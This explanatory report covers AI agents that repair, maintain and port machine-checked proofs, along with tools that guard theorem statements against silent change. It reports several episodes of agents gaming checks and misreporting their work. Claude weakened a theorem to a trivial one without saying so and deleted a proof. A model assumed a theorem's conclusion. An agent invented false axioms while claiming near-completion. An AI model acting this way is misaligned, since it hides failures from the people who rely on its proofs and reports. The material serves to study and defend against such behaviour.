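Most of the design was in place before Codex started. Between November 2024 and March 2026, people had added the remembered sets to the code, worked on the specification of the write barrier and verified the function that processes remembered locations. The proofs for single-generation collection, the loop over the generations and the whole collector still had to be repaired or finished.

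Codex worked on these from 22 April to 3 May 2026. It read the project, edited proofs, ran Rocq and tried to fix whatever failed. It could also query Rocq for the open goals at any point in a proof, so it didn't rely on error messages alone. Codex was the first to suggest the condition "no unrecorded backward edge" and to define it in Rocq. Wang then had to decide whether this was the right condition for a mutable collector or merely one that made the scripts compile.

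Once Wang had accepted the invariant, much of the remaining work was to prove that each operation preserves it. In a typical case, the collector empties the remembered set of the generation it has just collected, and the proof must show that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is still recorded. The live objects have moved out of that generation, so its set no longer needs any entries. Pointers into other generations are recorded in other sets, which the collector does not change. Codex was good at stating and proving lemmas of this sort, which are tedious for people.

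Wang let Codex add lemmas freely but required it to discuss any new or changed definition. Codex could not add a precondition to a C function's specification without concrete evidence that the code needed it, and Wang rejected several proposed preconditions for lack of such evidence.

The rules also protected the final theorem, whose conclusion is that the objects reachable from the program's roots, and the pointers between them, have the same structure before and after collection. Mentioning the remembered sets in this conclusion would have been a shortcut, but it would have made the theorem less useful, because the sets are internal bookkeeping that a user of the collector should not have to know about.

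The proof treats the remembered locations as temporary roots. It first shows that collection preserves everything reachable from the ordinary and temporary roots together. This includes everything reachable from the ordinary roots alone, so the proof can then drop the temporary ones. The theorem has new assumptions about the remembered sets, but its conclusion is the same.

### The assumption that remained after the proof was finished

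Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, a serious problem emerged during a check of whether the specification of the C code guaranteed everything the theorem assumes. The specification still required that no older object point to a younger one. This requirement was carried from the top-level condition into the loop and then into each collection step.

All the proofs compiled, but the guarantee for the C code still excluded the programs that the extension was meant to support. It excluded them because of a requirement that came from the original proof, not from Codex, and that nobody had removed when the collector changed. The repair replaced this requirement with the new invariant throughout the specification.

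About a third of the 415 prompts that people gave Codex came after 29 April. Some of the later work was tidying, such as merging similar lemmas and updating old names. Measuring the effort only until Rocq accepted the theorem would have missed both the tidying and the most important correction.

### A compiler proof and a weakened theorem

In the CertiRocq project, which Paraskevopoulou reported on in February 2026, Claude Code also started from an old proof, about a related compiler step. That proof's assumptions were still sound, so Claude had a working model to follow. Both reports measure the agent's active time in the same way, leaving out gaps of more than 30 minutes:

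| | CertiGC | CertiRocq |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Codex | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 |
| Starting point | A proof with an assumption that had become false | A complete proof about a similar compiler step |
| Active time | 59 hours | 63 hours |
| Prompts from people | 415 | 114 |
| Tool calls | 13,305 | 6,538 |
| Size | 13,340 lines added and 3,557 removed | About 7,800 lines of new proof |

Codex needed more than three times as many prompts for about the same running time. A likely reason is that replacing an invariant raises more questions about what the theorem should mean than following an existing proof does. However, this comparison covers only two projects, with different agents and different people, and neither report gives the number of hours the people spent.

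A good template mattered a great deal in the CertiRocq project. Paraskevopoulou first asked Claude to complete a partial proof of about 1,200 lines that had been abandoned for months. Claude made some progress, then kept working without getting any further. It succeeded after starting again with the finished proof of the other step as a template.

But Claude also had to adapt the template rather than copy it. For the part that Paraskevopoulou considered conceptually simplest, it copied the old proof and tried to fix the errors one by one. This took 132 compilations for fewer than 900 lines, and in the end Paraskevopoulou corrected two tactics by hand. The prompt had asked for a "similar file", which may have encouraged the copying.

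The most worrying episode concerned programs that never finish. The compiler step names every intermediate result, so that f (g x) becomes roughly "let y be g x, let z be f y, return z". A correct compiler should turn a program that runs forever into another that runs forever. The proof usually gives each program a limited number of steps, called fuel. It must show that if the source program runs out of fuel when given n steps, the compiled program also runs out for some limit of at least n steps.

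For this compiler step, that statement is false. Applying one variable to another takes three steps in the source program but only two after compilation, so the compiled program can finish with too little fuel for the original, and it also finishes with any larger amount. Claude ran into this problem and, without reporting it, removed the condition "at least as large" from the theorem. It then chose zero as the amount of fuel. Every program runs out immediately with zero fuel, so Rocq accepted the altered theorem, but it was trivially true and proved nothing about programs that run forever.

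The change was discovered during the proof of the top-level theorem, which builds on the earlier results. When Paraskevopoulou asked about the problem, Claude explained it correctly and gave a counterexample, but could not fix the proof. The published theorem covers only programs that finish. Paraskevopoulou believes that counting steps differently would allow a proof for programs that don't finish.

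On another occasion, Claude got a file to compile by deleting a proof, and Paraskevopoulou had to tell it to put the proof back. In both projects, the serious problems were in statements that Rocq accepted, and they surfaced when someone tried to connect one result to the next. Connecting results is a useful check, but it can come late, and it does not cover the last theorem in the chain because nothing else depends on it. *CAPRI* (2026) describes a more direct safeguard, a separate program that checks whether a repair made only the edits the developer allowed.

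### Measuring how often changes break proofs

Case reports like these do not show how often ordinary changes break proofs or how hard the broken proofs are to repair. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) ran a controlled test in Lean. They made 458 modified versions of 185 small programs with specifications, using five kinds of edit that preserve a program's behaviour. A separate Lean proof showed that each modified version was equivalent to the original. They then ran the old proofs, unchanged, on the new versions.

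They tested 46 proofs by people and proofs by three open models trained for Lean:

| Edit | Human proofs that still worked | Model proofs that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| Give the function's result a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole function body into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |
| Move only the "else" branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Swap operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18% | 55–61% |
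| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88–100% |

Moving code into a helper function is one of the most common changes programmers make, and it broke most proofs from every source. All but one of the human proofs begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the edit, that definition is just a call to the helper, so the next tactic has nothing to work on.

On programs with both a human and a model proof, the model proofs survived more often, by 16 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. But these were short programs without recursion, and the human proofs were there only to check the quality of the original benchmark. The models also proved only 14% to 16% of the programs in the first place.

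Many of the broken proofs were easy to fix. Mandiga and Li tried a fixed set of repairs, each changing a single name in the script, on proofs that broke when an edit moved code into a helper. These repaired 51 of 54 human-written proofs and 58 of 85 model-written proofs. The share of proofs that break is therefore a poor guide to the work of maintaining them.

Upgrades cause damage on a larger scale. Ilin (2026), in *Lean Pool*, describes an archive of 211 mathematical projects in Lean, with 3.2 million lines of code, that AI agents maintain. When a new version of Lean or its main library, Mathlib, appears, a program rebuilds every project and assigns the ones that fail to repair agents. The archive's records show how many projects stopped compiling at each upgrade:

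| Upgrade of Lean | Projects tested | Projects that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

After the last of these upgrades, the agents' first round of repairs was not enough, but the whole archive eventually compiled again. The projects are mathematics rather than software, but renamed lemmas and changed tactics affect both. These maintenance records are not a controlled comparison of repair methods. Ilin also states that AI wrote nearly all of the paper apart from one page.

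A benchmark for proof repair would need real changes with a known good outcome. *APE-Bench* (2025) takes its tasks from the history of Mathlib. A program selects edits that developers made, and a model writes an instruction for each, such as to automate a certain proof with a newly available lemma. A new edit passes if it achieves that purpose, even if its text differs from the developer's. The tasks cover maintenance in general, and repairing proofs that a change has broken is only one part of that.

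Testing the same project on several versions of Lean is harder. *Lean Refactor* (2026) explains that research projects depend on particular versions of Lean and Mathlib, so changing the version breaks them before the test can begin. Its tests across versions therefore use competition problems, which have no surrounding project to maintain.

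## Keeping the theorem fixed while a model repairs the proof: the CAPRI experiment

A model can make a failing file compile by repairing the proof or by changing what has to be proved. Claude did the latter in the CertiRocq project, and Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only while proving a later theorem. The kernel can't detect such a change because it checks only the current version of the file.

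### How a project passes every check with the wrong theorem

Suppose a tank holds 100 litres, and a controller runs a pump whenever the level is below 90. The pump used to add 5 litres at a time, and a new one adds 15. After someone updates the number, an Isabelle file contains these three lines:

```
definition safe where "safe (level::int) = (level < 100)"
lemma fill_safe: "level < 90 ⟹ safe (level + 15)"
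  unfolding safe_def by linarith
```

The top line defines a safe level. The lemma states that pumping from any level below 90 leaves the tank safe. The proof replaces `safe` with its definition and calls a tactic for linear arithmetic. It worked for the old pump, but Isabelle now rejects it, and rightly, since pumping at 89 litres gives 104. The lemma is false, so no proof exists. A model told to make the file compile can still succeed with one small edit:

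| Edit | New text | What the lemma no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Weaken the conclusion | `"level < 90 ⟹ safe level"` | The level after pumping |
| Add an assumption | `"level < 90 ⟹ level < 85 ⟹ safe (level + 15)"` | Pumping at 85 to 89 litres |
| Change the definition | `"safe (level::int) = (level < 105)"` | Whether the tank overflows |

After any of these edits, the old proof script works again and Isabelle accepts the file. The file contains no placeholder for a missing proof and no new axiom, and the lemma keeps its name. The changed definition is the hardest to notice because the lemma's text stays the same.

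### A contract for each repair

*CAPRI*, published in August 2026, describes a tool of the same name that checks separately whether a proof is valid and whether the model was allowed to make the edit. Before a repair, the developer writes a machine-readable contract. For the tank, it would contain roughly this:

```
target:     fill_safe
editable:   Tank.thy, between the markers around the proof
forbidden:  sorry, oops, axiomatization, oracle
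build:      the complete project, in Isabelle2025-2
attempts:   at most 4
```

The forbidden commands are ways to get a file through Isabelle without a full proof. CAPRI applies each proposed edit to a fresh copy of the project. Isabelle builds the copy, and an independent checker compares it with the original. The checker requires that every byte outside the editable region is unchanged, that the target lemma still exists and that no forbidden command appears. If R is the original project, R' the edited copy and C the contract, the rule is:

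```
Accept(R, R', C)  =  Build(R')  and  Conforms(R, R', C)
```

`Build` depends only on the edited copy, so even a perfect kernel can't replace the comparison. All three edits to the tank file would pass `Build` and fail `Conforms`.

The checker also rejects harmless reformatting outside the proof, since it does not try to work out whether two versions mean the same thing. CAPRI's developers chose this strictness because an exact boundary is easier to check than whether an edit matters. Nobody has formally verified the checker, so it is part of the trusted computing base.

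### The experiment

The researchers took twelve failed proofs from four Isabelle projects that they maintain. Six were real failures from the projects' history, and the researchers made the other six by deleting working proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to repair each proof three times under each of five workflows, which gave 180 runs:

| What the model could edit | Attempts | Error message in the first prompt | Valid repairs | Accepted by Isabelle, but protected text changed |
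|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 1 | No | 22 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | 1 | Yes | 24 of 36 | 0 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | No | 32 of 36 | 3 |
| Whole file | Up to 4 | Yes | 31 of 36 | 3 |
| Proof only | Up to 4 | Yes | 29 of 36 | 0 |

In the workflows with several attempts, the model received the new error message after each failure. This mostly made it more consistent on proofs it could already sometimes repair. The number of proofs repaired at least once rose only from ten to eleven.

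Isabelle accepted 144 final candidates, but only 138 were valid repairs. The other six had altered text that the contract protected, and a developer who looked only at the build would have counted them as successes. In one of the six, the model had added the theorem's conclusion as an assumption. In the other five, it had deleted protected text around the proof.

All six came from two tasks in the same project, and the counts for each task imply that at least four came from the one that no workflow repaired properly. This suggests that the risk is greatest when the model can't find a legitimate proof, as with the tank.

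The model could not break the contract when it could edit only the proof, so the zero in the last row reflects the design of the interface rather than the model's behaviour. The proof-only workflow made 29 repairs and the full-file workflow made 31. The difference comes from one task, which the full-file workflow repaired twice and the proof-only workflow never did. The two workflows succeeded equally often on the other eleven tasks. In a later exploratory run with worked examples in the prompt, proof-only editing made 33 repairs out of 36, although the researchers also accessed the model through a different service.

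The sample is enough to show that a strong model sometimes makes such edits and that a successful build doesn't reveal them, but it is too small to show how often this happens elsewhere. Three runs on the same proof tend to have the same result, so 180 runs provide much less information than 180 different proofs would. The six violations are 4% of the accepted candidates, but all six came from those two tasks.

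### Why an instruction is not enough

Telling the model what it must not change would be simpler than enforcing a contract. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) relied partly on such instructions in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*. Their agent was using Verus, rather than a proof assistant, to prove the correctness of curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library used in the messaging app Signal.

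The agent was not allowed to change the specification, add axioms or break proofs in neighbouring modules. A program enforced only the first rule, which held through all 451 rounds, but the agent broke the other two. It reported that it had finished 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms it had invented, ten of them false, and another five that had broken neighbouring modules.

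In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 properties, so the difficulty of the proofs does not explain why the agent cheated. Sun and colleagues traced the invented axioms to very long sessions, in which the model kept rereading its own earlier work. Their system now uses programs to enforce all three rules.

### The double-tank case: drift through many small edits

A theorem can also change gradually, as a developer accepts edits one at a time. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development*, Woodcock, Leite and colleagues (2026) describe how this happened in one of their own projects before they protected it with CAPRI.

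The project models two connected water tanks. A pump fills the upper tank, which drains into the lower one, and a controller samples the levels at regular intervals and sets the pump. The first version had nine Isabelle files containing 100 named definitions and theorems, with ten proofs unfinished. The main theorem was supposed to establish four requirements:

- The tanks never overflow.
- The lower tank's level settles within a set time after its target changes.
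- The level then stays near the target.
- The system behaves acceptably for enough of the time.

ChatGPT proposed proofs and lemmas, and the developer built the project, returned the errors and chose which versions to keep. The archive contains 59 distinct versions, of which 36 did not build. The project grew to 16 files and finally compiled with no placeholders or added axioms. When the researchers compared it with the first version, they found that 16 of the original 100 declarations had changed in substance. The most serious change was to the main theorem:

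```
intended:  valid parameters and a closed-loop run
             imply  no overflow, settling, tracking, availability

drifted:   valid parameters, settling, tracking, availability
             imply  no overflow, settling, tracking, availability
```

The new theorem proves only that the tanks don't overflow, because it assumes the other three requirements. The project still exported the result as `double_tank_end_to_end_assurance`. The definition of safety had also changed from a level below the tank's capacity to a level at or below it, so the monitor for the running system would have reported no problem with a tank filled to the brim.

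Some of the 16 changes were necessary. They defined several concepts that the first version had left undefined, including what it means for the water levels to follow the tank's differential equations, and added assumptions that the argument needed. A ban on all changes would have blocked these too. The researchers classified the changes themselves, and nobody independent has reviewed the classification.

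To rescue the project, they kept both versions. The original nine files defined the task, and the 16-file version supplied lemmas and lessons from failed attempts. They then worked through ten proof obligations in order, each under its own CAPRI contract. Each accepted result became the protected starting point for the next. Where possible, a contract allowed changes only to a proof. If a step needed a new definition or a different statement, the developer had to approve a wider contract that named the change. The contract for the last step, for example, allowed edits to four files and protected the rest.

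They finished all ten obligations on 31 July 2026. The main theorem no longer assumes any of the four requirements directly. It instead assumes that the water levels over time fit a detailed description, which includes clauses about safety and tracking. Nobody has yet proved that the pump, sampler and controller produce levels that fit it. Much of what originally had to be proved is therefore still assumed, but the missing proof is now recorded as a separate obligation, DT-R011.

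### ProofPatch: comparing meaning instead of text

CAPRI's byte-by-byte comparison suits a task in which only one proof may change. In a project that people and agents edit every day, it would flag every change of notation. Comparing only the text of each theorem would avoid some false alarms but miss changes to definitions, such as the new meaning of `safe` in the tank example.

Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, present a tool for Lean, published in November 2026, that compares elaborated statements. An elaborated statement is the form the kernel checks, after Lean has expanded the notation and filled in whatever the author left implicit. ProofPatch computes a fingerprint for each theorem or definition d:

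```
R(d) = H( F(d), R(u1), ..., R(un) )
```

F(d) is the fingerprint of d's own elaborated statement and, if d is a definition, of its body. The u's are the project definitions that d uses, and H is a hash function, whose output in practice changes whenever an input does. The formula leaves out proofs because the kernel checks them and they don't affect what a theorem states.

In Che and colleagues' example, `clamp lo hi x` moves x into the range from lo to hi, `score x` is `clamp 0 100 x`, and the theorem `score_nonneg` states that a score is never negative. Someone changes the definition of `clamp` from `max lo (min hi x)` to `min hi (max lo x)`. The two definitions agree unless lo is greater than hi. For example, `clamp 5 0 7` changes from 5 to 0. Every proof in the file still compiles, but the fingerprint of `clamp` changes, which changes the fingerprint of `score` and then that of `score_nonneg`,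 even though `clamp` doesn't appear in the theorem's text.

A reviewer can approve a statement, lock it or do both. If an edit changes a locked statement or definition, ProofPatch blocks the edit. If an edit changes anything an approved statement depends on, ProofPatch returns the statement for another review. The lock check also fails if a locked theorem disappears, because agents sometimes erase theorems when they migrate a project. When a fingerprint changes, the kernel first checks whether the old and new versions are equal by computation. If they are, existing approvals and locks remain in place.

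Che and colleagues compared this with text-based methods on 229 pairs of consecutive versions of files in Mathlib. They assumed that someone had reviewed every theorem, 12,898 reviews in all:

| Method | Reviews sent back | Relevant changes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the text of each statement | 94 | 78 |
| Also compare the text of everything the statement names | 308 | 47 |
| Also compare the commands around that text | 1,831 | 1 |
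| ProofPatch | 118 | 0 |

ProofPatch's zero follows from the design of the test, which defines a relevant change the same way the tool computes it. The more useful finding is that text approximates that definition badly. Even ProofPatch causes some unnecessary work. Of the 118 reviews it sent back, 26 were for theorems that stated the same facts as before, because the new version of a definition was provably equal to the old one but not equal by computation.

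Other projects have also moved away from comparing text. *FormaTheoria* (2026) hashes statements as the kernel records them, because Lean code can alter a statement in ways that may not be visible in the source. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tests models on mathematical conjectures, uses comparator with a trusted copy of each statement. A trusted copy works for a fixed problem, but ProofPatch is meant for projects whose statements keep changing.

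### Results on 1,527 statements and 344 agent runs

A fingerprint can show that a statement hasn't changed, but not that the original was correct, so ProofPatch also checks each statement automatically. It searches for a counterexample, looks for assumptions that contradict each other, and drops each assumption in turn to see whether the theorem still holds without it.

Che and colleagues tried these checks on 1,527 statements labeled by whether each matched its informal version. Most were textbook exercises that models had translated into Lean. The checks for counterexamples and contradictions flagged 47 statements, 45 of them correctly according to the labels. The other two are false when n = 0, so their labels may be wrong. Adding the check for unnecessary assumptions raised the total to 85 flagged, 75 of them correctly.

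However, the checks found only 5% to 8% of the faulty statements. Most of the rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the informal version could reveal.

The 344 agent runs used Qwen3.5-122B, an open model. In 144 of them, the agent had to repair a proof. In the other 200, the researchers altered a theorem, usually making it false, then locked it and asked the agent to prove it. The agent usually returned the file unchanged or wrote a proof that did not compile. In 13 runs, it changed the locked statement or left a placeholder in the proof, and ProofPatch rejected all 13. In at least four of these, the only violation was a leftover placeholder, so the runs did not test the locks very hard.

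### When the specification should change

In one of the refused files, the agent had corrected the locked statement by restoring an assumption that the researchers had deliberately removed. ProofPatch was right to refuse the edit because the agent had no authority to make it. But locking a statement also preserves any mistakes in it, so an agent needs a way to report a bad statement without changing it.

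The most convincing report is a machine-checked proof that the statement is false. *Maestro* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean system that can't edit its target theorem but can return such a proof. The system refuted 22 statements from published benchmarks, and most of these statements contained translation errors. One was supposed to state that f(1/2) is irrational, but it contained `f 1/2`, which Lean parses as f(1)/2. Five statements about software relied on a faulty definition of swapping two array entries. Most of the errors had simple fixes.

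A refutation does not show what to change. The counterexample for the tank, a level of 89, proves only that at least one of the pump, the lemma and the definition is wrong. When Maestro writes a program for a fixed specification, it treats a counterexample as a fault in the program and sends it back to the agent that wrote the code. If the specification is wrong, a person has to correct it.

A statement can also be true, and so have no counterexample, but be too weak to support the next proof. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had a procedure for such statements in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*. Their agents wrote Rocq proofs about liblzma, a widely used C library for decompressing files, and could not change any definition, theorem statement or function specification.

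One agent got stuck because a loop invariant allowed a state in which the decoder was about to copy uncompressed data while an inner decoder was only partly set up. The agent reported why its goal did not follow from the invariant, why the C code could never reach that state, and which condition would exclude it. The person responsible for the specification checked the argument and approved adding the condition. Agents then had to prove the stronger invariant at nine places in the code.

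Some statements need less protection. Sun and colleagues lock the library's public specifications and the definitions behind them, but let the agent revise the helper lemmas it has written. If the agent makes one of these lemmas too weak, the proof of the public specification fails. Reviewers can then concentrate on the statements that determine what the final result means, though locking a specification does not correct one that was too weak from the start.

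For approved changes, CAPRI uses a new contract that names the permitted edit and keeps the old obligation on record. ProofPatch requires and logs a reason for removing a lock. These records matter because the same edit can hide a fault in one case and be a legitimate correction in another. Adding `level < 85` to the tank lemma hides an overflow if the controller still pumps at 89 litres, but it is correct if an engineer has reprogrammed the controller to pump only below 85. Isabelle accepts the lemma in both cases, so someone has to check the controller.

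## Moving a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean

CAPRI and ProofPatch compare each statement with an earlier version in the same language. That no longer works when a project moves to another proof assistant, because someone has to rewrite every definition and theorem. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) describes such a move. One expert directing many coding agents moved the core of CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The first audit of the translation found that 1,091 theorem statements had turned into `True`, even though the builds had passed.

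### What CompCert guarantees

A compiler translates source code into assembly, the instructions a processor runs. If the compiler makes a mistake, a proof about the source code may not hold for the assembly. CompCert is a verified C compiler intended for life-critical and mission-critical software. Its main theorem is that whenever it compiles a C program successfully, the assembly behaves only as the source allows. Behaviour means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or crashes.

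The theorem does not require the assembly to do everything the source allows, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. Suppose f prints "a", g prints "b", and a program computes f() + g(). C does not fix which call comes first, so the source allows both "ab" and "ba". The compiled program may print "ab" every time, but it cannot print "aa".

The guarantee no longer applies if the program does something that C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem also allows the compiler to report an error instead of producing code. As Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, so only testing can show that a verified compiler is useful.

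CompCert works in a series of passes, each of which makes one change to the program. Each pass has its own proof relating the program's state before the change to its state afterwards, much like the refinement proofs for seL4. Finding the right relation can be difficult. For example, one pass assigns variables to the processor's few registers, and two variables can share a register if the program never needs both at once. The relation for this pass must require a variable to equal the contents of its register only while the program may still use the variable's value, because the register may otherwise hold a different variable.

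The first version of CompCert had 42,000 lines of Rocq, 76% of them proof, and took about three person-years. By 2018, it had about 100,000 lines and had taken six person-years, according to the Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers*. The part of version 3.17 that the agents moved to Lean has 149,038 lines in 154 files.

### Why the proofs need rebuilding

Much recent work on AI and proof uses Lean, while CompCert and many projects that build on it exist only in Rocq. Rocq proof scripts don't run in Lean, which has different tactics, libraries and lemma names, and a somewhat different logic.

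Translating the proof scripts directly rarely works. *ITPEval* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gave five models one attempt at each translation of a file between the proof assistants Lean, Rocq, Isabelle and HOL Light. The best model produced a working proof file 10.5% of the time. The best rate was 29.7% on self-contained files with their own definitions but only 5.2% on files from real libraries, which suggests that differences between libraries cause much of the difficulty.

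People can do the work by hand, but the Lean version of Iris took a large group of contributors several years. De Medeiros and colleagues report that agents, introduced late in that project, produced a first version of one Iris-based logic within a few days.

The agents first rewrote CompCert's definitions and theorem statements in Lean, then looked for new proofs, using the Rocq proofs as a guide. They ran in Codex, at first with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 17 September with its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

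| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Share of recorded tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Set the scope and test risky design choices | 11–17 August | 11% |
| Translate definitions and theorem statements | 17–20 August | 3% |
| Audit and repair the translation | 20 August–2 September | 59% |
| Rebuild proofs automatically | 2–21 September | 27% |
| Finish the remaining proofs with human guidance | 21–22 September | 1% |
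| Assemble and test a working compiler | 22–24 September | under 1% |

### Settling the definitions first

A proof that cites a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement, so once all the statements exist, agents can work on thousands of proofs at the same time, including proofs that cite lemmas nobody has proved yet. But if a shared definition is wrong, agents working in parallel can finish hundreds of proofs that rely on it before anyone notices, and correcting the definition can break all of them.

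The project therefore began by testing the riskiest choices on a small scale. The agents identified 30 potential problems and ran five groups of experiments. One problem was that CompCert uses an infinite sequence to represent the output of a program that runs forever. Rocq supports this kind of data directly, but Lean 4.33 does not. The agents instead used a function that takes a position in the sequence and returns the event there. If a program alternates between printing "a" and "b" forever, the function returns "a" at even positions and "b" at odd ones. They tested this design by rebuilding one of CompCert's arguments about programs that run forever before adopting it.

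Another experiment concerned memory. A compiler can move values around, so its proofs need a relation between the source program's memory and the compiled program's memory. The agents tried a deliberately weak relation, which required only that each source cell hold the same value as its counterpart:

| | Source cell x | Source cell y | Compiled cell z, counterpart of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
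| After storing 1 in x and in z | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The relation holds at the start but fails after one matching pair of stores, because y no longer equals z. Proofs about stores need CompCert's full relation, which rules out such overlaps. Discovering this after translating all the passes would have led to much more work.

The agents then divided the project into 166 units: 154 corresponded to the original files and 12 supplied shared definitions. Each definition had a single owner, and agents working at the same time could not edit the same files. The agents translated definitions and exact theorem statements but left most proofs for later, recording each missing proof as an obligation.

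### The 1,091 erased statements

Other agents compared the translation with the Rocq source. In 1,091 places, they found `True` where there should have been a theorem or a generated fact. The following lines show the same kind of change in a simple theorem:

```
theorem add_swap (n m : Nat) : n + m = m + n := Nat.add_comm n m
theorem add_swap : True := trivial
```

The first version states that the order of addition doesn't matter and proves it with a library lemma. The second is the most extreme form of statement weakening, because it replaces the statement with `True`, a proposition that holds by definition. The kernel correctly accepts `trivial`, the built-in proof of `True`. But the new statement doesn't mention n, m or addition, so a later proof can't use it to swap two numbers in a sum. It can't help prove anything else either, since anything that follows from `True` is provable without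 it.

The builds had passed partly because the file that was supposed to build the whole project imported none of the translated files, so Lean had compiled only that one file. Correcting the imports would not have exposed the erased statements, however, because a theorem whose statement is `True` compiles without errors.

If the agents had started on the proofs at this point, they could have finished 1,091 of them immediately without proving anything about the compiler. As in CertiRocq, a gap would have become apparent only when it affected a later proof.

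After the agents restored the statements, there were ten more broad rounds of review. Across all 11 rounds, the number of units with a critical finding peaked at 104 and fell to one in the last. A targeted recheck then closed the remaining findings. Some findings were about missing evidence that a translation was correct, rather than a known error.

A later finding shows that even a logically equivalent definition can cause problems for later proofs. Rocq's library defines membership in a list by cases: an item is either the head of the list or in the tail. The translation instead defined it as "some element of the list equals this item". Later proofs used induction over the two cases, which the new definition didn't provide. The agents restored the original definition and proved the other as a lemma.

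Review used more than twice as many tokens as automatic proof work. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could perhaps have stopped the review earlier, because the third round found the last problem with widespread effects. The review was also incomplete, since 25 of the 166 units had no accepted result in the last check of the obligations, and the expert waived two planned final checks.

### Rebuilding 4,908 proofs in parallel

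The accepted list contained 4,908 obligations, 170 of which already had proofs. Agents usually received up to four related obligations from one file. Larger batches could exhaust the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), while smaller batches made agents reread the same definitions more often. If an agent proved only some of its batch, the harness kept those proofs and reassigned the remaining obligations one at a time.

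The harness accepted a proof only if the theorem had exactly the agreed statement, the existing definitions and proofs were intact, the project built, and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. An agent that suspected that a statement was faulty had to report it instead of changing it.

Automatic work raised the number of completed proofs to 4,437. The expert then stopped it and opened guided sessions for the remaining 471 obligations. More than a third of these were in the foundations for integers, and others were spread across memory, values and compiler passes. Each session focused on one file. The expert decided what to work on, allowed longer time limits and started new sessions when the old ones grew too long, while the agents devised the proofs.

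These sessions exposed two errors in floating-point arithmetic that the reviews had missed. One was in a function for converting between number formats. If a program took 1.0 in single precision, widened it to double precision and converted the result to an integer, it got 0. Four theorems about these conversions were therefore false, and the agents disproved them in Lean before repairing the function. The other error was in a theorem that had lost two assumptions about the number format, and the agents found a counterexample to it. In both cases, the agents showed that the translation was wrong, not just that the proof was hard.

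By 24 September, all 4,908 obligations had proofs. A check of 75,348 declarations found no project-specific axioms. The ported core has 391,963 lines of Lean, more than twice as many as the Rocq files it came from.

### What the expert contributed

The expert sent 1,071 substantive messages during the project. Of these, 951 organised the work, 117 reviewed or discussed technical points, and only three gave technical direction:

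- The expert tentatively suggested replacing the erased statements with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder. An agent explained that this would leave the statements themselves unspecified. The agents should restore the exact statements and leave only the proofs missing.
- The expert offered CompCert's own register allocator as a fallback if the agents' prototype proved difficult to repair. The records don't show that they used it.
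- The expert later told the agents to write an allocator like CompCert's instead of patching the prototype, which overrode an agent's recommendation.

These numbers are strong evidence that the agents supplied nearly all the technical ideas for the port. They don't measure the time or expertise the job required, because they leave out reading and thinking, and one message can matter more than a hundred others. The decisions to end the review and stop the automatic runner count as organising work, but they required judgment.

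Wang and colleagues contrast the six weeks with the "several dozen person-years" they estimate went into CompCert. The Hasp Project reports a far lower figure for 2018, six person-years. Neither figure is a fair comparison for a port, because CompCert's developers had to choose the definitions, find the right theorem for each pass and work out the arguments, while the agents started with all of these. The agents also used at least 83.5 billion tokens, mostly from rereading text, and the project reports no price.

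Smaller projects suggest that agents can also build new verified languages and compilers. *Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes ten agents that built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. Rinard (2026), who also worked on the CompCert port, used Claude Code to write and verify Axon, a new compiler in Lean. A new compiler doesn't have to match an older one, but someone still has to decide whether its theorem describes the intended language.

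### Checking the Lean version against the original

Lean's kernel verifies that the new compiler preserves the meaning of C programs, as defined in the Lean files. It can't process the Rocq files, so it can't check whether they define C the same way. Nobody has proved the two versions equivalent. The evidence that they agree comes from the audits and from differential testing, which runs both compilers on the same inputs and compares the results.

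The most informative tests compared the compilers' complete intermediate programs after each of nine stages, because two compilers can produce programs with the same output even if one has missed an optimisation. At the higher optimisation setting, the intermediate programs matched at every stage for all 18,807 test programs. Wang and colleagues also altered several passes to check that the comparison could detect errors, and it detected every altered pass on at least one program.

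They also ran 202 functions from the Lean specification on 37.4 million inputs and got the same results as the Rocq versions. The final programs produced different output in 37 of 22,062 tests. Two of these involved undefined behaviour. In the other 35, the program passed data to code from a different compiler, which expected the data in another place.

These tests are good evidence that the compiler itself was translated faithfully, but much weaker evidence that the theorem's definition of C was, because they never execute that definition as a whole. If the translation had mistakenly classified every program with a loop as undefined, the theorem would guarantee nothing about a program once it reached a loop, but the compiler would produce the same assembly and every test would still pass. Only the audits could catch such an error, and agents carried those out too, so the auditors may have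 shared some of the translators' misunderstandings.

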